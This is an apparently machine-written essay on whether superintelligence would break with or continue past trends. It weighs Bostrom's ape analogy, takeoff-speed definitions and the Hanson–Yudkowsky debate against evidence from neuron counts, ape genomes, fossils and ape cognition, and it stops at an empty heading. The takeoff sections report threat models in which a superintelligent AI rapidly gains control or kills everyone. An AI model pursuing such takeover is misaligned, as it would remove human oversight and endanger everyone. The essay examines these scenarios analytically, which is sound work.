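# Would machine superintelligence be a break in the history of intelligence or a continuation of trends?

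## The claim and four meanings of a break

Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. People who study the future of artificial intelligence disagree about how such an intellect would arrive. Some expect it to carry on trends that already run through computing and the economy. Others expect a break in the history of intelligence, on the scale of the one between human beings and the other apes. Bostrom made the comparison with apes in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*

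The talk starts from how unusual the present is. If the Earth were one year old, our species would be ten minutes old and the industrial era two seconds old. Technology is the immediate cause of this recent burst, Bostrom says, but the ultimate cause lies further back, in the brain. He compares Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 word-like symbols, with Edward Witten, the physicist who set off the second revolution in superstring theory. Laid out in steps, his argument runs like this:

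1. Everything people have achieved depends on the human mind.
2. Human and ape brains are basically the same thing. Ours is somewhat larger and may have a few tricks in its wiring.
3. Only about 250,000 generations separate us from our last common ancestor with apes. Complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so the differences cannot be too complicated.
4. Relatively minor changes therefore took our lineage from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles.
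5. Further changes that significantly altered the substrate of thinking, meaning the physical stuff that does it, could have enormous consequences.
6. Machine superintelligence might be such a change.

Bostrom's conclusion is weaker than it sounds. He hedges it twice ("could have potentially enormous consequences") and credits the last step to "some of my colleagues". The six steps include no date or speed, so someone could accept all of them and still expect machines to improve by a few percent a year for two centuries, as long as the total improvement was enormous.

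Predicting a break from this requires several more premises, most obviously a link between brains and chips. Kanzi and Witten both think with neurons, and differ in how many they have and how those neurons are wired. So evidence about changes of design within one substrate is being used to support a conclusion about replacing that substrate. Bostrom fills this gap by pointing out that transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, but that is a separate argument from physics and has to be judged on its own.

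Human evolution is also a selected example, since we notice it because a modest change in the brain had vast effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* relays a comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden break. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second step led to spaceships. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that a threshold lay between chimpanzees and people. But it also means that the size of a change in the brain is a poor guide to the size of its consequences, which weakens the argument that a bigger change of substrate must bring bigger results.

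Finally, a forecast of a break requires that machines skip the stages in between, or pass through them so fast that the half-capable versions never have much effect. Bostrom says later in the talk that he expects AI to pass the human level quickly, but the comparison with apes does not establish this.

### Four things "break" can mean

People on both sides use "break" for quite different patterns. Each row of the table illustrates one pattern with invented scores for seven years, except that an outsized consequence has two rows, one for the cause and one for the effect.

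| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discontinuity | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| Change of pace | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| New kind of ability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Outsized consequence: the ability | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Outsized consequence: its effect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 510 | 520 |

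A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measure far above its past trend. Its size is the number of years the advance would have taken at the earlier pace. In the table, the measure rises 20 points in year five instead of the usual one, a discontinuity of 20 years, and then the old pace resumes.

A change of pace is a lasting rise in the rate of progress with no jump in level. Here progress rises from one point a year to five and stays there. If both rows continue, the change of pace overtakes the discontinuity in year nine, at 38 points to 37, although it can look milder because no step stands out from the ones after it.

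A new kind of ability has no earlier trend, so the step from 0 to 1 can't be measured in years of previous progress. For this reason, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats such cases separately. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI with the full breadth of human ability.) Large jumps in existing trends seem to be rare, but every measure that starts at zero has to leave zero at some point. A machine doing something no machine has done before is therefore weak evidence of a break, unless the thing itself is very important.

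An outsized consequence, or threshold effect, is a large change in outcome produced by a small, smooth change in ability once some point is passed. In the table, the ability gains one point every year, but its effect leaps in year five. Bostrom's comparison fits this pattern best, since he stresses that the changes to the brain were minor and only their results were huge. AI Impacts similarly reads the human case as a sign of discontinuous progress in the returns to intelligence, and perhaps not in intelligence itself.

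Progress can also be alarming without a break in the curve. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. After four years it is about 8. A year later it is 24, and a minor journal might report an improvement on a benchmark. After six years it is 73, and after seven it is 219 and society is unrecognisable, though the growth rate never changed. The final year looks like three years of progress to someone who expected the previous year's gain in points to repeat, but like one ordinary year to someone who had noticed the tripling. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, another post on the blog, compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerous to ski.

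### Christiano's test

"Takeoff" is the usual word for AI's shift from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. These labels give little guidance on what to look for, and in 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that is easier to check. Takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

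World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. The question is whether the world would have several years of unprecedented growth before growth became even faster. Christiano expects it would. He reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky goes through this argument line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

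"Gradual" understates how fast a takeoff of Christiano's kind could be. The whole takeoff could happen within a few years, which would make it moderate by Bostrom's labels, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes it as much faster than any mainstream view.

A worked example in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows roughly where the line falls. It assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1 and the total from 1.01 to 2. That is just short of a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the example barely passes the test.

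If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only 1/8, since the total then goes from 1.125 to 2.25. In the four years before, AI had added just an eighth to the economy, so no four-year doubling comes first and the test fails. Yet AI output grew at a steady rate throughout, with no discontinuity. Christiano's test measures how steeply output rises, so a failed test would not show that AI itself had jumped.

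Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, applied the same rule to estimates of world output since prehistory. He looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times as many. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years after never having doubled within 4,000, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, though records for that period are sparse. By this standard, the Industrial Revolution was gradual.

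Yudkowsky objects that world output is the wrong thing to watch. He told Christiano that he expected growth to stay around 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone within seconds. Regulators can keep a useful AI off the market for years, and he thinks world output tends to return to its earlier trend after most shocks, so the economy could look normal while AI became far more capable.

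An argument from the opposite camp supports him here. Reducing Suffering, a site that defends the view of AI as a continuation of trends, argues that a breakthrough in one area is a small part of the whole, and gives the example of an economy made of 100 equally important parts. If one part suddenly grew tenfold, the total would rise by 9%. This is a good reason to expect smooth output, but it also means that smooth output might be weak evidence about whether some part of AI had just leapt, at least until the leap spread to the other 99 parts.

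### From Good to the 2008 debate

The idea of a break is older than the comparison with apes. The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that people would build one within the twentieth century. They didn't, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the date. Good mainly described a change of pace, in which progress in AI speeds up further progress in AI.

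The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought evolution into the argument with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which predicted "change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His analogy is about speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which works by testing each variation in the real world. People can run the tests in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to run such tests faster still would put us in a regime as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals.

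In the table's terms, Vinge expected both a change of pace and a new kind of ability. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind run very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would be something better than a fast human mind. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight.

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself extremely fast.) Hanson began by arguing that tools often help to improve other tools, and that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

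Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was right about where computing was going and years ahead of everyone else, so it was well placed to pull away from the world through self-improvement, if any small group could. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

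Yudkowsky answered that the human brain had stayed the same in all of Hanson's cases. Scientists had built on earlier science, but Engelbart's engineers had the same kind of brain as the first farmers. He argued that an AI able to redesign itself would change the thing doing the improving, so a curve drawn through past growth would be no guide. Such a curve would still hold if the next big invention were instead a series of drugs worth five IQ points each. In that case, he could well believe that the economy would speed up only to a doubling every seven years or so.

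In *Hard takeoff* (2008), a post from the same debate, Yudkowsky wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, but he also gave reasons for doubt. The two lineages have been apart long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the gap could be the sum of a cascade of changes rather than one last missing part. The comparison also might not apply to AIs that programmers build.

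Another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Surprised by Brains* (2008), is a dialogue between two observers who have never seen an intelligence and are arguing over what early humans might do. The sceptic reasons that because chimpanzees share 95% of the human genome, they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The example shows how a sensible extrapolation can fail, but not how likely the next one is to fail. Yudkowsky admitted in the discussion below the post that the dialogue did not settle anything.

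Hanson also argued that even a real break need not give all the gains to whoever gets there first. Chimpanzees could not copy what made human brains better, because useful genes hardly ever cross between species. The gains from farming and industry were spread less unevenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily between groups. How unevenly the gains from AI are spread would then depend on how easily its advances leak, which we can't infer from the shape of the growth curve.

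### What hangs on the answer

The speed of takeoff affects how much warning people get. If takeoff is gradual, as Astral Codex Ten explains it, people will notice the enormous change before it becomes most dangerous. Researchers can test AIs that are slightly below human level and learn from their mistakes, and governments have time to act. But many companies and states will be competing, with nobody really in charge. If takeoff is sudden, the mainstream view may still be that transformative AI is decades away on the day it arrives. Any safety method would have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever owned the first such system would be in control. So someone who expects a gradual takeoff has reason to work on policy and institutions, while someone who expects a sudden one has reason to work out the technical details now.

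I would be wrong, though, to equate a smooth curve with a useful warning.

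## How human brains differ from ape brains

Bostrom's comparison holds only if the changes that turned an ape brain into a human one were small. The evidence from cell counts, genomes and fossils is much stronger for some senses of "small" than for others.

### Counting neurons

For years, textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion without citing a source. Suzana Herculano-Houzel recalls in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that when her group asked senior neuroscientists for a source in 2007, none could name one.

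Neurons are packed more densely in some parts of the brain than in others, so counting them in a few thin slices and scaling up can give a very inaccurate total. Herculano-Houzel's method, the isotropic fractionator, removes this unevenness by destroying the tissue. She cuts a brain into blocks and grinds each block in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei intact. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei in the resulting liquid equals the number of cells. She adds a dye that makes the nuclei glow, counts them in a few tiny samples, and scales up to the full volume. An antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons then shows what fraction of the cells are neurons.

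Neuron counts can depend heavily on the method used. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion neurons in a whale's cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, after half of it was cut into 148 blocks. An earlier estimate based on slices was 12.8 billion. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, in a brain that weighs little more than half as much as the whale's.

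The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel's 2013 review, *The Remarkable, Yet Not Extraordinary, Human Brain as a Scaled-Up Primate Brain*, compares this number with what would be expected in rodent and primate brains of the same weight. Neurons get larger as brains do in rodents, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only 10 or 11 times as heavy. A rodent brain as heavy as a human's would therefore have about 12 billion neurons, while a primate brain of that weight should have about as many as a human brain does.

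The same rule predicts 28 billion neurons for a chimpanzee and 33 billion for a gorilla. If these predictions are right, people have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, rather than the four times in Yudkowsky's comparison. The gap is narrower in the cortex, where people have about twice as many neurons as gorillas or orangutans. The human cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but holds only 19% of its neurons, much as in other mammals.

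The human brain's place on the primate line is the best evidence for continuation, because it means evolution could produce our brain by extending the existing trend, without changing how primates build brains. Herculano-Houzel thinks the main obstacle was food. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the extra 60 billion or so that separate us from an ancestor with an ape-sized brain need about 360, which great apes probably can't spare on a raw diet. She suggests that cooking allowed our ancestors to get the extra energy from their food.

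This account has weaknesses. The review predicted that people would have the most neurons of any animal, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, then counted 257 billion in an African elephant. Of these, 97.5% are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, which leaves only about 6 billion elsewhere. So the claim that neuron counts explain intelligence now rests on counts in the cortex, a change that came after the total had wrongly ranked elephants above people.

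The human count of 86 billion neurons is also uncertain. The mathematician Alain Goriely, in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), points out that it comes from only four men, so the true average for men could be anywhere from about 73 to 99 billion. The only other count he found, from five elderly women, averaged 67 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. The human total could therefore be anywhere from about 2.4 to 3.5 times the 28 billion predicted for chimpanzees. Goriely also warns that scaling rules for other species rest on small samples. This uncertainty doesn't support the claim that people have extraordinarily many neurons, because the lower count would put us slightly below what the primate scaling rule predicts.

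The number of neurons may not explain ability at all. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) argues that the evidence is ambiguous even among primates, the group that researchers have studied most. Neuron counts also seem to vary widely among people. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024), three studies of the cortex each found a range of at least twofold, for example from 7.2 to 14.4 billion neurons. Some of that variation may be counting error. If it is real, some people differ from each other in cortical neurons by as large a factor as the average person differs from a gorilla, even though they differ far less in ability.

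Human brains are about three times the size expected for a primate of our weight, and *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution* (2019) reports that this excess grew at an accelerating rate along our lineage. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011) argue in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules* that great apes may instead be the exception, because their bodies are unusually large. Brain size relative to body size is a poor guide to ability. Capuchin monkeys, for example, have larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, but perform worse on cognitive tests.

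### Wiring, cell types and growth

Two brains with the same number of neurons can be wired differently. One obvious place to look for differences is the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which helps with planning. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) found that it holds about 8% of the cortex's neurons in people and other primates alike, which is evidence against the idea that evolution added neurons mainly at the front. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an older figure from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who put the prefrontal cortex at nearly 30% of the cortex in people and 17% in chimpanzees. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Brodmann's figures are shares of the cortex while the 2016 figure is a share of its neurons, and anatomists don't all draw the boundary of the prefrontal cortex in the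 same place.

Some differences in wiring follow from size alone. According to Herculano-Houzel's review, the number of cortical neurons with long-distance connections in primates grows as N<sup>0.841</sup>, where N is the number of neurons in the cortex. Doubling N therefore multiplies the long-distance neurons by about 1.8, and their share of cortical neurons falls by a tenth. Connections become more local in a bigger primate cortex without any new instruction, and someone comparing wiring diagrams could mistake this for a separate innovation.

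Other differences are harder to explain this way. Scientific American describes networks for language, toolmaking and imitation that are stronger in people than in other primates. It also describes changes to the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in reward, that probably make people more attentive to social signals. These differences look like Bostrom's "few tricks". They could greatly affect what people learn from one another, even if they involve a small part of the brain.

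Fewer differences are known at the level of single cells. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* (2026) reports that almost every brain structure and cell type in a mouse also occurs in primates. *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex* found that in chimpanzees, as in people, neurons at the front of the brain have more elaborate branches than those in the areas for touch and movement. A 2026 survey, *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum*, found that neurons make up a similar share of the cells in the striatum of both species. Researchers may still find finer differences between cells, but human brains can be distinguished from chimpanzee brains without a new kind of neuron.

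Human brains differ from ape brains in how long they grow. Herculano-Houzel cites an observation by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon that the human brain keeps growing as though it belonged to a larger body. A few genes could prolong growth in this way.

### What the genomes add

The best-known measure of our similarity to chimpanzees is the claim that our DNA differs by 1%. Larger numbers began to circulate after *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) presented nearly gapless genomes for six ape species. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome did not line up one-to-one with another species' genome. For humans and chimpanzees, the figure was around 13% to 15%.

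Both numbers can be right. People and chimpanzees differ by about 1.2% if we compare only the letters of DNA that line up, and the larger figure includes every letter in every gap. The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025) gives the example of a 60-letter stretch in which one letter differs between the species and one species has an extra run of nine letters. That is two mutations, or 3.3%, but ten unmatched letters, or 16.7%.

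By that larger measure, though, chimpanzees differ from one another by almost 9% and gorillas by up to 14%, so two gorillas can differ more than a person and a chimpanzee do. Much of the difference must lie in repetitive DNA that is gained and lost with little effect, and some of it reflects the difficulty of lining up repeats. The 2025 genomes therefore don't show that the changes to our brains were larger than people had thought.

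But the old figure of 1.2% never showed that the differences were small. A genome has about three billion letters, so 1.2% of it is more than 35 million differences. Presumably most of these have no effect on the brain, but we can't tell from the percentage how many do.

The new ape genomes include long stretches of copied DNA that earlier methods read badly, and several genes that only people have lie inside them. Portside's *What the Complete Ape Genome Is Revealing About the Earliest Humans* explains that after DNA is copied within a genome, one copy can change while the other keeps doing the original job. Evan Eichler, one of the leaders of the genome project, says in *what ape genomes are teaching us* that such rearrangements and new genes may have mattered much more than biologists believed.

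*NOTCH2NL* is the clearest case of a genetic difference that could help explain why humans have more neurons than chimpanzees. It is a partial copy of an older gene, and *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (2025) reports that its protein seems to appear only in the developing human brain. There it delays progenitors, the cells that divide to produce neurons, from turning into neurons themselves, so they can make more progenitors first. If the pool of progenitors doubled with each extra round of division, two extra rounds would give four times as many neurons, which is more than the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Real brains don't grow this regularly, but the calculation shows how a short delay could have a large effect.

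*Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* describes studies in which adding the gene to embryonic mouse brains increased the number of progenitors. Removing it from human organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, made the organoids smaller and caused their cells to mature too early. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* links missing copies of the gene to unusually small heads in people, and extra copies to unusually large ones.

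These genes also depend on each other. Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues put two of them into mouse embryos and chimpanzee organoids (*A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, 2025). *NOTCH2NLB*, one version of *NOTCH2NL*, enlarged the original pool of progenitors. *NBPF14* led their offspring to become a second kind of progenitor, which is especially abundant in the developing human brain. With both genes, the second pool grew while the first kept renewing itself.

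*ARHGAP11B* has a similar effect on progenitors, and when researchers put it into marmosets, a small monkey, the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. *SRGAP2C* changes the brain's wiring rather than the number of cells. In mice, it makes the connections between neurons mature more slowly and increases the number of connections. If human evolution needed both kinds of gene, "a scaled-up primate brain" describes the human brain's cell count well but leaves out the changes in its wiring.

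Other changes affect the switches that turn genes on and off. To find them, geneticists look for stretches of DNA that barely changed in other species but changed quickly in our lineage. With a single human genome, it's easy to mistake one person's mutation for a change everyone shares. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification* (2026) therefore compares eight sets of human chromosomes with twelve from other apes. One mutation in a switch can alter the activity of many genes. However, The Panda's Thumb cites earlier work in which gene activity in the brain differed particularly little between people and chimpanzees.

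The small number of DNA changes probably means that little new machinery had to evolve. Yoo and colleagues date the split from chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, which matches Bostrom's 250,000 generations if each lasted 22 to 25 years. That is a short time for complicated machinery to evolve, but plenty for changes that make existing machinery run longer. Counting mutations doesn't show how simple their effects are, though, because a simple change to machinery that is already complicated can have complicated results. For example, a mutation that prolongs growth also affects which neurons come into contact and how much of the wiring forms after birth.

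### Fossil brains

Fossil skulls can show when the brain grew, which the genomes of living species can't. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) puts braincase volume at about 350 millilitres in the earliest members of our lineage and at a peak of 1,499 millilitres in our own species. That increase averages about four cubic millimetres per generation over seven million years.

Herculano-Houzel's review applies the primate rule to the skulls of extinct species to estimate how many neurons they held. Brain size is the only evidence these species provide, but the estimates give a sense of scale.

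| Group | Neurons (billions) |
| --- | --- |
| Chimpanzee (predicted) | 28 |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* (predicted) | 27–35 |
| Early *Homo* (predicted) | 50–60 |
| *Homo erectus* (predicted) | 62 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals (predicted) | 76–90 |
| Living people (counted in four men) | 86 |

Researchers disagree about how smoothly brain size increased in our lineage. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed the fossil record and separated increases within each species from differences between species. They found that most of the increase took place within species and was faster in more recent ones. On this view, no big-brained species suddenly replaced a small-brained one. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* disputes that the increase was smooth, citing long periods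 with no growth. The answer depends partly on which skulls belong to which species, which is often unclear.

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, avoids the problem by sorting skulls by date. He finds little change from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, little change until 700,000, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago. He also estimates that average brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, about the same as biologists see in living animals. A hundred such changes in one direction would have moved the average by 15 standard deviations, so most must have cancelled out. The brain could apparently have evolved to be larger far faster than it did, which fits the idea that something like food limited its growth.

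None of these studies shows a discontinuity, but they could easily miss one. Gingerich groups his skulls into periods of 100,000 years, or about 4,000 human generations, so a burst of growth lasting a few hundred generations would not show up. Skulls also preserve almost nothing about how a brain was wired.

### Neanderthals and the small-brained species

Neanderthals are a problem for any theory that rests on brain size. Their brains were as large as ours, at roughly 1,350 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. They died out about 40,000 years ago without leaving anything like cities. Our own species hadn't built cities by then either, so this doesn't prove that Neanderthals were less intelligent. But it does show that a species can have brains as large as ours for a very long time without spectacular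 achievements. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* adds that Neanderthals and more modern people evolved large brains by separate paths, so their brains may have been organised differently despite being the same size.

*Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, stood about a metre tall and had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres. That is within the range of living apes, yet it seems to have made sophisticated tools and may have crossed the sea. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres and lived at the same time as Neanderthals. Its discoverers have argued that it buried its dead, which other researchers dispute. If just the claim about the Flores tools is right, a brain with about as many neurons as a chimpanzee's could do things that no chimpanzee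 does, and the difference would have to lie in how that brain was organised or in what members of the species learned from each other.

### Brain size among living people

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a positive link, though they note that earlier summaries disagreed about its size. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives correlations of 0.24 across more than 8,000 people, 0.31 in a re-analysis of only healthy adults, and 0.276 in a British sample of 18,426.

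A correlation of 0.276 means that brain volume accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score about four IQ points higher on average, though the link may not be causal. Men have substantially larger brains than women on average, yet their average scores differ little or not at all.

The line relating brain size to IQ among people can't be extended to apes. Suppose one standard deviation in human brain size is about 10% of the average. A chimpanzee's brain, at around 400 grams against 1,500 for a human's, is then about seven standard deviations below the human average, and the line puts a chimpanzee roughly 30 IQ points below a typical person. Many people score that low and can talk, so the true gap must be much larger. Either brain size matters much more across species than among people, or most of the gap comes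 from something other than size.

### In what sense the changes were small

Bostrom's best-supported claim is that human and ape brains are basically the same. Their cells are much the same, the human cortex has the usual share of the brain's neurons, and the total number of neurons is about what one would expect for a primate brain of that size. But his phrase "somewhat larger" understates the difference. If the predictions for apes are right, no other living primate has half as many neurons as humans do.

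The changes in each generation were also small, and the genes that researchers have tested mostly adjust processes that already existed. That supports his claim that the differences can't be too complicated, if it means that few new processes had to evolve. The "1%" figure is not evidence for or against the claim. Nor does the genetic evidence show that a single final change turned an ape into a person. Several genes affect the number of neurons, at least one affects their connections, and nobody knows how many such changes were necessary.

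The connection between these changes and everything people have built is the weakest part of the argument. Neanderthals had the neurons too, and our own ancestors had them for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed.

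## What apes and children can do, and what culture adds

People achieve little without learning from others, although Bostrom credits the human mind with everything they have achieved. Edward Witten learned to talk from his family and physics from other physicists, so his success depends on what earlier generations knew as well as on his brain. To find out how much the brain contributes, we would have to compare people with apes who had been taught the same things. Kanzi's upbringing came closer to providing that teaching than any wild ape's could.

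### Kanzi

Kanzi, who died in 2025 aged 44, was a bonobo, a close relative of the chimpanzee. When he was an infant, researchers tried to teach his adoptive mother to use a keyboard whose symbols stood for words. She learned very little, but Kanzi, who was there only to be with her, began using the symbols without being taught. He also came to understand spoken English sentences.

*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) describes a nine-month comparison of Kanzi and a child with similar experience of language. Kanzi could follow requests he had never heard before, such as one to put a ball on some pine needles, and he knew that putting water in the Coke was different from putting Coke in the water. He had more trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", apparently because he had to keep more things in mind. His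 own utterances averaged 1.15 morphemes (the smallest units of meaning, so "balls" has two) and never got longer, while the child's average grew from 1.91 to 3.19.

Kanzi's upbringing gave him abilities that wild bonobos don't show, but a similar upbringing gives a child far more. So Kanzi is evidence that culture can improve an ape's mind and that the brain limits how much. Comparing him with Witten is less informative, because Witten differs from him in both species and education and is also far more able than most people.

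### The same tests for apes and toddlers

A fairer comparison uses many ordinary apes and children too young for school. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved or choosing the larger of two quantities. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some tasks.

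| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Seeing what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

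The children did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks, even though a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, which children then use to acquire their other skills.

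The social gap depends heavily on three trials in the battery in which the subject watched someone solve a problem. These trials made up one of the three scales averaged into the overall social score. Without that scale, the children would average about 69% and the chimpanzees 49%, which cuts the gap from 38 points to 20. The children were also better at physical tasks that involved working out a hidden cause, such as the source of a noise. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the human speciality might therefore be reasoning about anything unseen, including other people's thoughts.

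Age is a bigger problem, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the equal physical scores come from comparing toddlers with apes that were nearly grown up. Human adults would do far better, but by then they have had years of schooling and their brains have matured, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Social skill is also not enough on its own, since dogs beat chimpanzees on social tasks of this sort but have built nothing.

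### A difference in kind

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue against Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ only in degree. Many animals notice when two things look alike, but Penn and colleagues think only people notice when two relations are alike even though the things themselves are not, as when a child sees that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. They think this ability lies behind language, logic, and our ideas about forces and other minds, which we cannot see. They also say the gap between human and animal minds is too deep for language or culture alone to explain.

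Some animals pass tests that seem to require an idea of sameness. In one, an animal that sees a matching pair, AA, has to pick BB rather than CD. If it sees EF, it has to pick GH rather than JJ. Apes and baboons have passed versions of this test. But Penn and colleagues point out that an animal could succeed without any idea of sameness, by choosing the display that looks about as varied as the one it was shown.

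They cite an experiment in which two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. When the sample shrank to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the icons matched, but could only guess when they differed. This is what we would expect if the baboons used the shortcut. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 4 bits for 16 different icons, 1 bit for two different icons, and 0 for any number of identical icons. Two different icons are therefore much easier than 16 to mistake for a matching set.

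Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that chimpanzees who have learned symbols for "same" and "different" can compare relations, and that members of the crow family can match displays by whether the shapes, colours or sizes within each display are the same. Children under about four often fail too, unless someone gives them a word for the relation. This evidence looks more like a difference of degree, though the shortcut might explain some of the animals' successes, and matching tasks that rule it out are hard to design.

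The disagreement about evolution is smaller than the phrase "difference in kind" suggests. Penn and colleagues accept that evolution leaves no unbridgeable gaps, and in their reply to critics they conclude that their view is closer to Darwin's than to those of many of their contemporaries. They describe a gap between species alive today. Extinct species could have had intermediate minds, in which case there was no discontinuity in evolution.

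### A difference in capacity

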